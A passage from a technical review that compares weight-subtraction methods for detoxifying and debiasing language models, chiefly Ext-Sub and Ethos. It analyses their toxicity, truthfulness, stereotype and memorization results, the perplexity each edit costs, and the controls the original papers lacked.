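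| Ext-Sub | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.169 | 10.5% | 21 |

The best Ext-Sub model gave 12 toxic answers, compared with 25 for the Alpaca-GPT4 expert. That drop is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the answers as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference between the two methods is smaller. Plain subtraction gave 20 toxic answers, about 1.5 standard errors more than the best Ext-Sub model, and the matching gap for WizardLM is about 1.6. Since every model answered the same instructions, comparing them instruction by instruction might be more decisive. The figures also slightly favour both methods, because Hu and colleagues report the best strength for each and describe no separate set of instructions for choosing it.

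When the two methods subtract similar amounts of the toxic delta, they perform almost equally. Plain subtraction of 0.4 left 20 toxic answers, and Ext-Sub, which subtracted 0.5, left 18. Ext-Sub does better overall because it can subtract more before the text breaks down.

Plain subtraction might also have done better in its original form. Zhang and colleagues started the toxic training from the expert and subtracted only the change, which gives

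(1 + λ)θ⁺ − λθ_toxic.

This has the same form as the Ext-Sub formula, with an amplified expert and a subtracted toxic module. The toxic module here already contains most of the expert, so the net effect differs from doubling the expert's influence. The baseline in the Ext-Sub experiments is θ⁺ − λθ⁻, with a separately trained toxic module, so it subtracts instruction-following skill from the expert without restoring any. The original version removed 14 of Alpaca-LoRA's 20 toxic answers, while the Ext-Sub baseline removed 5 of 25. These results are not strictly comparable because the experts differ, but Ext-Sub's advantage might shrink against the original recipe.

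### Repetition at higher strengths

Hu and colleagues also measured 4-gram repetition across a range of strengths. The clearest account is of a different edit, which removes untruthfulness. For that edit, they had ChatGPT write false answers to the instructions used to train the experts, then trained anti-experts on those answers.

With the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, plain subtraction made text noticeably repetitive when λ exceeded 0.6, while Ext-Sub kept improving truthfulness without serious degradation. Hu and colleagues describe a similar trend for WizardLM and for toxicity, but concede that plain subtraction reduces toxicity slightly more than Ext-Sub at the same λ. This follows from the closed form, since at equal λ Ext-Sub subtracts half as much of the toxic delta. A fair comparison of the repetition curves would therefore match plain subtraction at 0.6 with Ext-Sub at 1.2. Ext-Sub would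 still do better, because its truthfulness with this expert was highest at λ = 2, where it subtracts the entire anti-expert.

The sample answers show how the two methods fail. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the unedited expert wrongly chose the tortoise. After plain subtraction at λ = 0.6, the model made the same mistake and kept repeating that the tortoise can move slowly and steadily. At λ = 1 it gave a one-line answer, then wrote further turns for both the user and the assistant, alternating between tortoise and hare. Ext-Sub produced normal prose at every strength shown. At λ = 0.6 it correctly called the tortoise slower. At λ = 1 it was evasive, saying the outcome would depend on the terrain and the weather, but added that hares are generally faster.

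The runaway conversation looks like a loss of instruction training, which includes learning to stop at the end of an answer. The untruthful anti-expert was trained on the same instructions in the same layout as the expert, so the two models' rows may be very similar. If the rows have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, plain subtraction at λ = 1 leaves only 20% of the expert along its own direction, while Ext-Sub leaves 110%. Preserving the expert's contribution is probably Ext-Sub's most useful property. Orthogonal removal would also preserve it, at exactly 100%, but Hu and colleagues did not include that method in their comparison.

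### Truthfulness and swapped anti-experts

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the Alpaca-GPT4 expert chose the correct answer 33.3% of the time. Plain subtraction at λ = 0.2 raised this to 33.5%, and Ext-Sub raised it to 35.0% at λ = 1 and 36.0% at λ = 2. Ext-Sub's gain was smaller for WizardLM, from 31.3% to 32.7% at λ = 1, compared with 32.4% for plain subtraction.

Hu and colleagues then swapped the anti-experts, pairing each expert with the untruthful delta from the other data set. At λ = 1, the swapped anti-experts worked better than the matching ones on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 36.1% rather than 35.0% for Alpaca-GPT4 and 33.9% rather than 32.7% for WizardLM. One possible reason is that a swapped anti-expert has less in common with the expert. By the closed form, a lower cosine makes e longer and strengthens the expert more along its own direction.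 The advantage did not always extend to written answers. ChatGPT judged 25.0% of the WizardLM expert's answers to be true before Ext-Sub, but only 22.8% after Ext-Sub with the swapped anti-expert.

### Subtracting toxicity and untruthfulness together

Hu and colleagues also applied Ext-Sub twice to each expert, once with the untruthful anti-expert and once with the toxic one, both at λ = 1. Unlike with plain subtraction, the order affects the result, because the second step compares its anti-expert with a row that the first step has already changed.

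| Expert and method | Toxicity score | Toxicity ratio | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, plain subtraction of both at λ = 0.2 | 0.157 | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Ext-Sub, untruthfulness first | 0.115 | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Ext-Sub, toxicity first | 0.097 | 5.0% | 35.5% |
| WizardLM, plain subtraction of both at λ = 0.2 | 0.200 | 16.5% | 31.3% |
| WizardLM, Ext-Sub, untruthfulness first | 0.162 | 10.5% | 33.0% |
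| WizardLM, Ext-Sub, toxicity first | 0.154 | 11.5% | 32.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the order of subtraction matters significantly, especially for toxicity. The closed form suggests why. The second step multiplies the current row by a factor greater than 1, and that row already contains the first anti-expert with a minus sign, so whichever anti-expert comes first is subtracted at more than half strength. Toxicity should therefore be lower when the toxicity anti-expert comes first. Both toxicity scores and the Alpaca-GPT4 ratio fit this prediction, but the WizardLM ratio went the other way. The evidence for an order effect is weak because these ratios differ by only four answers for one expert and two for the other.

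At λ = 1, Ext-Sub with only the toxic anti-expert left 18 toxic answers for Alpaca-GPT4 and 27 for WizardLM. Adding the untruthfulness edit lowered these to between 10 and 14 for Alpaca-GPT4 and between 21 and 23 for WizardLM, although that edit has no obvious connection to toxicity. Each application of Ext-Sub amplifies the expert again, so we would expect this drop if amplifying the expert reduces toxicity. With plain subtraction, adding the untruthfulness edit changed WizardLM's count only from 32 to 33. The untruthful delta might instead contain something that also contributes to toxic answers, and plain subtraction at λ = 0.2 might be too weak to reveal it. Only the amplified-expert control can separate these explanations.

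### Other models and modules

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, to check that the method was not specific to LLaMA. They also tried prefix-tuning on LLaMA-7B. Prefix-tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a set of extra vectors that the model processes as though they came before the text.

| Setting | λ | Toxicity ratio | 4-gram repetition |
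|---|---|---|---|
| OPT expert | – | 15.0% | 22.1 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.2 | 13.0% | 23.0 |
| Ext-Sub | 0.6 | 11.5% | 23.1 |
| LLaMA expert with prefix-tuning | – | 13.5% | 10.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.2 | 11.0% | 14.8 |
| Ext-Sub | 0.2 | 10.0% | 12.3 |

Ext-Sub again had the lowest toxicity, but it gave only three fewer toxic answers than plain subtraction on OPT and two fewer with prefix-tuning. All three OPT models, including the unedited expert, exceeded the repetition limit of 20 that Hu and colleagues set for the main toxicity test. With prefix-tuning, Ext-Sub increased repetition less than plain subtraction did, as it had with LoRA.

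The truthfulness results on OPT do not clearly support the split. On TruthfulQA, Hu and colleagues report 30.7% for the expert, 31.0% for plain subtraction and 30.6% for Ext-Sub. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognize false answers, plain subtraction raised accuracy from 63.3% to 69.7%, while Ext-Sub raised it only to 64.4%.

### What the toxicity edits cost

In the main text, Hu and colleagues test general abilities only after the untruthfulness edits, using λ = 0.2 for plain subtraction and λ = 1 for Ext-Sub. Both methods stayed close to the expert. Ext-Sub was slightly weaker at reasoning and better at following instructions, and they conclude that neither method caused a significant loss. Amplifying the expert would probably also improve instruction following.

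The toxicity edits appear only in the appendix, which Hu and colleagues left out of the version published at the AAAI conference in 2024. That version refers readers to the longer preprint. In the preprint's table of general abilities, icons mark which anti-expert each row used. The last three rows for each expert are almost certainly the toxicity edits, because their strengths (0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 for Alpaca-GPT4, and 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4 for WizardLM) are exactly those in the toxicity results and match no set of untruthfulness edits.

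The last column averages six scores, from two prompting methods on each of three control tasks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM (school mathematics) and Big-Bench-Hard (reasoning puzzles).

| Model | λ | MMLU, no examples | GSM, with written reasoning | Big-Bench-Hard, direct answer | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 expert | – | 32.5 | 11.5 | 31.4 | 25.1 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.4 | 32.2 | 11.0 | 30.6 | 24.5 |
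| Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 32.0 | 9.5 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Ext-Sub | 2.0 | 31.2 | 6.5 | 25.9 | 22.6 |
| WizardLM expert | – | 32.9 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.2 | 32.6 | 13.5 | 30.6 | 25.1 |
| Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
| Ext-Sub | 1.4 | 30.8 | 11.5 | 26.6 | 23.7 |

The strongest Ext-Sub edit, which gave the best toxicity result, lowered the Alpaca-GPT4 expert's average score by 2.5 points, mainly because of losses in reasoning. Its mathematics score nearly halved, but this was a drop from 23 to 13 correct answers on a sample of only 200 problems. The drop on Big-Bench-Hard is more convincing because it occurred in both experts. Factual knowledge declined much less. With five worked examples in the prompt, the Alpaca-GPT4 expert's MMLU score fell only from 33.1 to 33.0.

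The untruthfulness edit at λ = 2, by contrast, lowered the average only to 24.8. The main text's reassuring result on general abilities therefore does not extend to the toxicity edits. The toxicity edits may lower the average more because the toxic anti-expert, which was trained on different instructions, has less in common with the expert, and Ext-Sub changes the expert more when the two differ more.

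Across both experts, every model with a lower toxicity ratio also had a lower average on these tests. Ext-Sub reduced toxicity further than plain subtraction did without producing repetitive text, but these results don't show that it loses less reasoning ability for the same reduction in toxicity. It is also unclear from them whether the loss comes from subtracting the toxic delta or from amplifying the expert.

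### An independent test on Llama 3

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested Ext-Sub as a baseline for their own method on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a newer model that already follows instructions. They had each model continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times, took the highest Perspective API score for each opening, and averaged these scores. On the challenging openings, Ext-Sub lowered the average from 0.73 to 0.44 and plain subtraction lowered it to 0.45. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.21 to 7.86 with Ext-Sub and to 10.41 with plain subtraction. Ext-Sub reduced toxicity about as much as plain subtraction but raised perplexity far less, which is the best evidence in its favour.

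However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, because Ext-Sub needs an expert and the plain-subtraction baseline used only a toxic module. An expert can lower perplexity on its own. Xie and colleagues first subtract a module trained on toxic text and then add one trained on data they want the model to retain. Adding 0.3 times the second module reduced perplexity from 7.81 to 6.87, below that of the original model, but raised the toxicity score from 0.34 to 0.47. This is a reason to doubt that amplifying an expert would always reduce toxicity.

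When Xie and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to write code while keeping its ability to do mathematics, Ext-Sub removed less of the coding ability and more of the mathematical ability than plain subtraction did. The original model solved 69.3% of the coding problems and 74.4% of the mathematics problems. After plain subtraction it solved 1.9% and 65.2%, and after Ext-Sub it solved 6.6% and 55.3%. The ten-point gap in mathematics is far larger than the reported standard errors of about 1.3 points.

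In the remaining test, the model was supposed to stop recognizing names of people in a text while still recognizing other kinds of terms. Ext-Sub and plain subtraction cut accuracy on people by about the same amount. Ext-Sub better preserved recognition of organizations, locations and concepts, but the score for dates (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.72 to 0.26 with Ext-Sub and to 0.49 with plain subtraction.

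Xie and colleagues call the decomposition unstable across their tasks and suspect that adding two opposing modules is too simple to find general knowledge. They also found that their retain and forget modules acted in largely separate output directions. The rows could still be similar, because they describe a module's inputs, and two modules can respond to the same inputs while changing different outputs. But if the rows were also close to orthogonal, Ext-Sub would have labelled about half of each forget row as general skill, whether the task was toxicity, coding or names.

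## Ethos: filtering the toxic delta in the singular directions of the model's weights

Ext-Sub finds general skill by comparing the toxic delta with a second delta. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) instead measure how far toxic training moved the model along each singular direction of its weights. They treat the small movements as general skill and the large ones as toxicity, and subtract only the large ones. They reason that a pre-trained model already has plenty of general skill, so more training on ordinary English should barely move it, while training on something unfamiliar should move it a lot.

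Ethos also adds to the model a reference delta trained on non-toxic comments. Based on estimates from the published experiments, nearly all the protection against damage in the main detoxification test came from this delta rather than from the filter.

### The procedure

Gao and colleagues train rank-16 LoRA modules and attach them only to the query and value matrices in each attention layer. For each such matrix W, Ethos takes six steps.

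1. Fine-tune the model on non-toxic text from the same source as the toxic text. For Civil Comments this means about 23,000 comments with a toxicity score of 0.0, as many as there are toxic ones. The result is the reference delta ΔW_ref and an adapted matrix, W′ = W + ΔW_ref.
2. Take the SVD of the adapted matrix, W′ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and collect the output directions u as the columns of a matrix U and the input directions v as the columns of a matrix V.
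3. Fine-tune the original model separately on toxic text to get the toxic delta ΔW_tox, and express it in those directions: S = UᵀΔW_tox V.
4. Replace every entry of S whose absolute value is below a threshold ξ with zero. Call the result S̃.
5. Turn the surviving entries back into a weight change, ΔW̃ = U S̃ Vᵀ. This is the toxicity-specific component.
6. Add the reference delta to the original weights and subtract the filtered toxic delta: W_new = W + ΔW_ref − λΔW̃.

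The threshold is 3% of the largest absolute entry in S:

ξ = 0.03 × max |S|.

Gao and colleagues tried thresholds of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% on the smallest versions of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, chose 3%, and used it everywhere. As future work, they list an algorithm that would find the best threshold for each layer.

Step 3 discards no information. The columns of U and V are complete sets of orthogonal directions, so U S Vᵀ equals the toxic delta exactly, whatever the delta contains. Any separation of toxicity from general skill therefore happens in step 4.

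To measure what the filter adds, Gao and colleagues also tested a variant without it, which they call Ethos-uf:

W_new = W + ΔW_ref − λΔW_tox.

The unfiltered variant adds one fine-tune and subtracts another, without using the singular directions. This is much like methods that subtract matched fine-tunes so that their shared skills cancel.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the adapted matrix W′ is the one from the earlier SVD example, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), singular values 4 and 2, and directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), here divided by √2 to give them length 1. Suppose also that the toxic delta has rows (1.04, −0.97) and (−0.98, 1.01). Its four entries are about equally large, and nothing about them suggests a split. In the singular directions of W′, the same delta becomes

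| | Input direction v₁ | Input direction v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction u₁ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Output direction u₂ | 0.02 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of one tenth of the largest entry, ξ is 0.2 and only the 2.0 is kept. At the 3% that Ethos uses, ξ would be 0.06, with the same result. Turning that entry back into weights gives the toxicity-specific component, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The rest of the toxic delta, with rows (0.04, 0.03) and (0.02, 0.01), is the shared component, which stays in the model. At λ = 0.6, the strength used for the OPT models, the final matrix has rows (2.4, 1.6) and (1.6, 2.4).

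Plain and filtered subtraction would give almost the same matrix in this example, because the surviving entry holds 99.9% of the delta's squared length. A real delta has millions of entries, and the small ones together could hold much more than 0.1%. Gao and colleagues plot the entries for three layers of OPT-1.3B and find most of them close to zero, with some large exceptions, but they do not report what share of the delta's length the filter removes.

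The threshold also depends entirely on the largest entry. If that entry were 0.4 instead of 2.0, a threshold of one tenth would be 0.04, and the entry of 0.05 would survive. Ethos would then class the model's movement in that direction as toxicity, even though the movement had not changed. Since the largest entry is always above the threshold, the filter labels part of every delta as undesired. If the model had been fine-tuned on recipes, the filter would select the largest changes that the recipes caused.

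### Entries off the diagonal

The original SVD pairs each input direction with a single output direction. Written in terms of these directions, W′ is a table with 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A diagonal entry of S, such as the 2.0, strengthens or weakens a connection that the matrix already has. The 0.02 is off the diagonal, so it creates a new connection, and an input containing v₁ now also moves the output slightly along u₂.

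Gao and colleagues acknowledge that S can have values off the diagonal, because the toxic delta and the adapted model do not share exactly the same components. They describe these values as approximation errors that the threshold can control. But U S Vᵀ equals the toxic delta only when these values are included, so the values are not errors. They are also far from rare, since only one entry in 4,096 lies on the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns.

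The off-diagonal entries also weaken the paper's argument that it is separating different kinds of knowledge. Gao and colleagues define two matrices W₁ and W₂ as holding orthogonal knowledge if W₁ᵀW₂ = 0, because their outputs for any input x are then at right angles:

(W₁x)·(W₂x) = xᵀW₁ᵀW₂x = 0.

Two pieces of the original SVD meet this condition, but two entries from the same row of S do not, because both push the output along the same u. In the example, the 0.02 and the 2.0 both push it along u₂, yet the filter assigns one to general skill and the other to toxicity. Even where the condition holds, a right angle between two outputs doesn't show that one is about grammar and the other about insults.

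Filtering entry by entry can also raise the delta's rank, which can make the edit larger to store. For example, a table with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.04) has rank one, since the second row is a fifth of the first. Changing the 0.04 to zero leaves rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank rises to two. Storing a filtered rank-16 module may therefore require the full matrix, whereas the result of Ext-Sub fits in a module of rank 32. This matters only when the edit is distributed separately, because an edit merged into the model's weights takes no extra space.

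### Does a large coefficient mean toxicity?

Gao and colleagues conjecture that a coefficient's size is linked to the kind of knowledge it represents. They argue that general knowledge should produce small coefficients because the model already has enough of it, and that undesired knowledge should produce large ones because training on an unseen task changes the weights significantly.

Both arguments rely on familiarity, which would separate toxicity from general skill if toxicity were new to the model and everything else in the toxic comments were familiar. But OPT-1.3B already gives toxic continuations 15.5% of the time on the test prompt, and it needs detoxification because it has learned toxic language. By the first argument, further training on toxic language that the model already knows should produce small coefficients, which the filter would then leave in place.

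Comment style could be the less familiar part. Gao and colleagues justify the fine-tune on non-toxic comments by saying that the pre-trained model lacks knowledge of the downstream task. If so, learning to write like a commenter is new learning, and by their second argument it should produce large coefficients. The toxic delta must also contain this learning, because the toxic fine-tune starts from the original model, not from the version already adapted to comments. Step 4 cannot distinguish a large coefficient for blunt, unsourced web argument from one for abuse.

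Using the adapted model to define the directions doesn't solve this. If the reference delta aligned the singular directions with comment style, the style in the toxic delta would be concentrated in fewer, larger entries, which the filter would be more likely to keep. Starting the toxic fine-tune from the adapted model might work better, because less of the delta would then be about comments in general.

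A coefficient's size also doesn't determine how much it affects the output, because each coefficient is multiplied by the input's component along its v. If the input in the two-by-two example has a component of 100 along v₁ and 1 along v₂, the 0.05 moves the output by 5 and the 2.0 moves it by only 2. For that input, the change that Ethos treats as marginal affects the output more than the one it subtracts. Measuring this on real text would require running the model and recording its internal signals, but the filter uses only the weights.

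Subtracting only the entries that the filter discards would test the premise directly. If those entries hold general skill, the model should get worse at ordinary text and remain just as toxic. This test requires no new training, but Gao and colleagues do not report it. Their experiment without the reference delta is similar, and its result counts against the premise.

### OPT-1.3B

For the main experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B on toxic and non-toxic comments for 96 steps each. They then generated 200 continuations per model from the same prompt Ilharco and colleagues used, and measured perplexity on WikiText-103. Every edit in the table uses λ = 0.6.

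| Version of OPT-1.3B | Toxicity ratio | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 0.222 | 12.516 |
| Toxic delta added | 52.0% | 0.590 | 12.421 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 0.037 | 16.649 |
| Filter, no reference delta | 1.5% | 0.045 | 16.603 |
| Reference delta, no filter (Ethos-uf) | 1.0% | 0.020 | 12.675 |
| Reference delta and filter (Ethos) | 0.0% | 0.014 | 12.589 |

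Plain subtraction raised perplexity by 4.133 points. Adding the reference delta avoided 3.974 of those points (96%), and the filter then avoided another 0.086 (2%). The remaining 2% of the increase is how much worse Ethos still is than the original model. The order of the two steps makes little difference to this estimate, since the filter avoided only 0.046 points (1%) when applied first, without a reference delta.

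The filter removed more than half of the small loss that the reference delta left behind. But a difference of 0.086 in perplexity is hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed. The toxicity ratios of 1.0% and 0.0% do not distinguish the two versions either, because they differ by only two continuations out of 200.

The row with the filter but no reference delta is the closest thing to a direct test of whether small coefficients hold general skill. Here Ethos took the singular directions from the original weights and, as usual, left the small coefficients out of the subtraction. Perplexity still rose by 4.087 points, 99% of the rise under plain subtraction, so almost all the damage to ordinary English came from the large coefficients, which Ethos classes as toxicity. The filter also kept most of what mattered in the delta, since subtracting the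 filtered delta had almost the same effect as subtracting the full one.

Gao and colleagues instead see the poor result without the reference delta as evidence that the delta is critical for aligning the singular directions, which then lets the filter separate general knowledge from undesired knowledge. But Ethos uses the reference delta both to change the directions in step 2 and as part of the final model in step 6, and their experiment removed it from both places at once. The unfiltered variant uses it only in the final model and still gets nearly the whole benefit, so alignment can explain very little of that benefit. Taking the directions from the original weights while still adding the reference delta at the end would show how much alignment contributes.

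A simpler explanation is that adding the reference delta restores the skills that subtraction removes. Suppose both deltas contain the same comment-writing skill, c. Plain subtraction at λ = 0.6 changes the model by −0.6c. Adding the reference delta makes the total change c − 0.6c = 0.4c, so the model has slightly more of that skill than it started with.

The perplexity results suggest that the toxic delta contained something useful for ordinary text. Adding all of it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.095 points, while subtracting 60% of it raised perplexity by 4.133 points. In contrast, subtracting all of the LoRA module that Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by only 0.23 points. The two experiments used different models and training settings, and one or both of these differences seem to determine how much useful content a method like Ethos could preserve.

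### The choice of strength and the missing control

Comparing all the methods at λ = 0.6 puts plain subtraction at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues also tested strengths from 0.3 to 0.8 and found that plain subtraction severely damaged the model above 0.5, while both versions with the reference delta stayed close to the original perplexity at every strength. Under the half-point perplexity limit that Ilharco and colleagues used, plain subtraction would have needed a strength below 0.6, which would have caused much less damage and probably left more toxicity. Ethos would very likely still do better, since it left no toxic continuations while raising perplexity by 0.07 points, but the gap in perplexity would be far smaller than four points.

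The OPT experiments also lack a control model with the reference delta added and nothing subtracted. Gao and colleagues note that Ethos-uf lowers toxicity partly by training on non-toxic samples. In the experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, such training alone cut GPT-2 Large's toxic outputs by more than 60%. A similar drop would take OPT-1.3B from 15.5% to about 6% without any subtraction. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the fall to 1.0% or 0.0% came from subtraction.

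### Smaller OPT models

The same comparison on two smaller models gives the filter a little more support on toxicity and even less on perplexity.

| Model and method | Toxicity ratio | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, original | 24.5% | 0.287 | 23.703 |
| Toxic delta added | 32.0% | 0.364 | 23.356 |
| Plain subtraction | 7.5% | 0.107 | 25.730 |
| Reference delta, no filter | 2.5% | 0.032 | 23.628 |
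| Ethos | 0.5% | 0.015 | 23.589 |
| OPT-350M, original | 18.5% | 0.225 | 18.562 |
| Toxic delta added | 36.0% | 0.420 | 18.188 |
| Plain subtraction | 4.0% | 0.053 | 20.257 |
| Reference delta, no filter | 5.5% | 0.081 | 18.312 |
| Ethos | 3.0% | 0.042 | 18.299 |

The filter lowered perplexity by 0.039 points on the 125M model and 0.013 on the 350M model. Both edited models predicted Wikipedia slightly better than the originals. Preserving general skill can't make a model better than the original, so the improvement must come from something else, most likely the additional training on comments.

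Across all three OPT models, the unfiltered variant produced 18 toxic continuations and Ethos produced 7, each out of 600, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors if the continuations are independent. However, OPT-125M was one of the models used to choose the threshold. Without it, the counts are 13 and 6 out of 400, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors.

It is not obvious why the filter would reduce toxicity. It makes the subtraction smaller, so it should protect general skill and, at best, leave the reduction in toxicity unchanged. The many small entries may behave like noise when subtracted, producing text that scores as more toxic. The result could also be due to chance, since in OPT-1.3B without the reference delta, the filter increased the number of toxic continuations from two to three.

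### Llama 2 and the 200-instruction test

Gao and colleagues also applied Ethos to Llama2-7B, a later model than the LLaMA-7B used in the Ext-Sub experiments. They made the reference delta by fine-tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and answers, and the toxic delta by fine-tuning on the toxic instruction pairs that Zhang and colleagues built. Llama 2 with the reference delta is an Alpaca model, so this experiment includes the control that the OPT tests lack.

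| Model | λ | Toxicity ratio | Toxic answers out of 200 | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (reference delta only) | – | 10.5% | 21 | 0.156 | 5.265 |
| Toxic delta only | – | 56.5% | 113 | 0.634 | 5.260 |
| No filter | 0.5 | 6.0% | 12 | 0.097 | 5.259 |
| Ethos | 0.5 | 5.0% | 10 | 0.087 | 5.258 |
| No filter | 1.0 | 6.0% | 12 | 0.107 | 5.273 |
| Ethos | 1.0 | 5.5% | 11 | 0.094 | 5.269 |

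Subtracting the toxic delta reduced the number of toxic answers from 21 to between 10 and 12. The drop to 10 is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The counts with and without the filter differed by two answers at one strength and one at the other, which is well within chance.

Gao and colleagues left plain subtraction out of this test because unmodified Llama 2 does not follow instructions. But their unfiltered variant subtracts a separately trained toxic module from an instruction-tuned expert, as the plain-subtraction baseline of Hu and colleagues does. This variant performed almost as well as Ethos. Even at full strength it raised perplexity by only 0.008 points, so a filter could have prevented very little damage by that measure.

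Perplexity may not reflect repetition, though. Hu and colleagues found that plain subtraction made LLaMA repeat itself, and Gao and colleagues did not measure this. They did run five control tasks: MMLU and Big-Bench-Hard, which Hu and colleagues had also used, plus DROP (reading comprehension and arithmetic), HumanEval (programming) and CRASS (causal reasoning).

Both edited models scored about as well as Llama 2 and Alpaca on all five. This is encouraging for subtraction in general, particularly since Ext-Sub's strongest toxicity edit reduced reasoning ability. But it is no reason to prefer the filtered version, because the unfiltered one kept its abilities too. Gao and colleagues present the scores as a bar chart and do not state how strong the edits were.

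The sample answers suggest that the edited model may hedge more even on harmless questions, a drawback that none of the five tasks would detect. Asked to describe the politician Jon Ossoff in a derogatory manner, Alpaca complied and the edited model declined. Both were also asked a harmless question, what the journalist Matt Taibbi thinks of "the hooligans". Alpaca wrote that he considers them a threat to society, while the edited model wrote that his opinion could vary with the context and went on to his criticism of large corporations. The hedge may be more honest, since neither model had any evident basis for an answer. But a model that hedges more about everything would also get lower toxicity scores. The paper lists user satisfaction and tests in specific domains among the measures that future studies should add to perplexity.

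### Stereotypes in GPT-2

The bias experiments provide the most consistent evidence for the filter. Gao and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, which contains 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. They trained on the more stereotypical sentences to get the delta to subtract, and on the less stereotypical ones to get the reference delta. They used λ = 2 throughout.

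To test the edited models they used StereoSet. Its language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful association to a meaningless one, and its stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to the opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score multiplies the two considerations:

combined = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50.

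A fluent model with no preference for stereotypes would get 100. The table gives the combined scores.

| Model and attribute | Original | Plain subtraction | No filter | Ethos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, gender | 58.09 | 66.48 | 66.24 | 67.94 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, race | 69.47 | 73.35 | 73.72 | 71.64 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, religion | 65.48 | 71.10 | 72.07 | 73.25 |
| GPT-2 355M, gender | 62.01 | 68.12 | 68.75 | 70.46 |
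| GPT-2 355M, race | 70.33 | 74.46 | 75.10 | 74.79 |
| GPT-2 355M, religion | 63.85 | 63.66 | 64.40 | 65.76 |
| GPT-2 124M, gender | 68.74 | 66.75 | 66.76 | 66.81 |
| GPT-2 124M, race | 74.76 | 77.17 | 77.17 | 77.37 |
| GPT-2 124M, religion | 67.02 | 73.49 | 74.61 | 74.78 |

Ethos had the best combined score of the three edits in seven of the nine comparisons. The unfiltered variant scored higher on race in the two larger models. On gender in the smallest model, Ethos was the best of the three edits, but all three lowered the model's combined score. With Ethos, the stereotype score barely changed, from 62.65 to 62.64, while the language score fell from 92.01 to 89.40.

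In that smallest model, Gao and colleagues also compared Ethos with two methods that do not subtract deltas. INLP removes the information that a linear classifier uses to detect an attribute such as gender, and SelfDebias prompts the model to recognize its biases. Ethos had the highest combined score on race and religion but the lowest on gender, where INLP scored 72.98.

The language scores support the filter more clearly. Ethos had the highest language score of the three edits in all nine comparisons, beating the unfiltered variant by 0.05 to 1.83 points. Each model was edited once and then tested on three attributes, so the nine results are not independent, but Ethos led on all three models.

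Part of this advantage could come from subtracting less. A lower λ would also protect the language score but leave more bias. The race results for the 1.5B model fit that pattern, since the language score was 0.71 points higher with the filter, but the stereotype score was 60.47 instead of 59.00. But on gender and religion in the same model, Ethos did better on both measures. A weaker subtraction would not normally do that, so the filter may have removed something other than bias from the delta. Comparing Ethos with an unfiltered edit at a slightly lower strength would give stronger evidence.

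Gao and colleagues explain the result with two example sentences, one claiming that women don't know how to drive and the other that men don't. The delta to be subtracted contains the context (the words about driving) plus "women", and the reference delta contains the same context plus "men". Ideally, the filter removes the context from the delta to be subtracted, and the edited model ends up with "context + men − women". Without a filter, λ = 2 would subtract the context twice and add it back only once, so there is good reason to expect the filter to matter more here than in the toxicity experiments, which used strengths of 0.5 to 1.0. But this reasoning holds only if the context produces small coefficients, which Gao and colleagues do not check.

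The training settings also undercut the paper's account of the reference delta. For the GPT-2 models, this delta was trained for only 8 steps, compared with 80 to 120 for the biased delta. Such brief training probably hardly moved the singular directions, which would explain why the unfiltered variant scored so close to plain subtraction. If the filter depended on the reference delta to align the directions, it should have failed here, but it still improved the language scores.

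### Memorized text in GPT-Neo

In their last experiment, Gao and colleagues tried to make GPT-Neo, an open model trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile, forget passages it had memorized. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and counted how often it produced the next 50 exactly. Because the passages were already in the model's training data, they used no reference delta for Ethos here, and the unfiltered variant was the same as plain subtraction.

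| Model and method | λ | Passages reproduced exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, original | – | 16.8% | 21.937 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.5 | 7.0% | 22.749 |
| Ethos | 0.5 | 7.0% | 22.771 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0 | 1.0% | 25.648 |
| Ethos | 1.0 | 1.0% | 25.671 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, original | – | 44.7% | 11.291 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.5 | 19.8% | 11.440 |
| Ethos | 0.5 | 20.8% | 11.430 |
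| Plain subtraction | 1.0 | 3.8% | 11.803 |
| Ethos | 1.0 | 4.4% | 11.772 |

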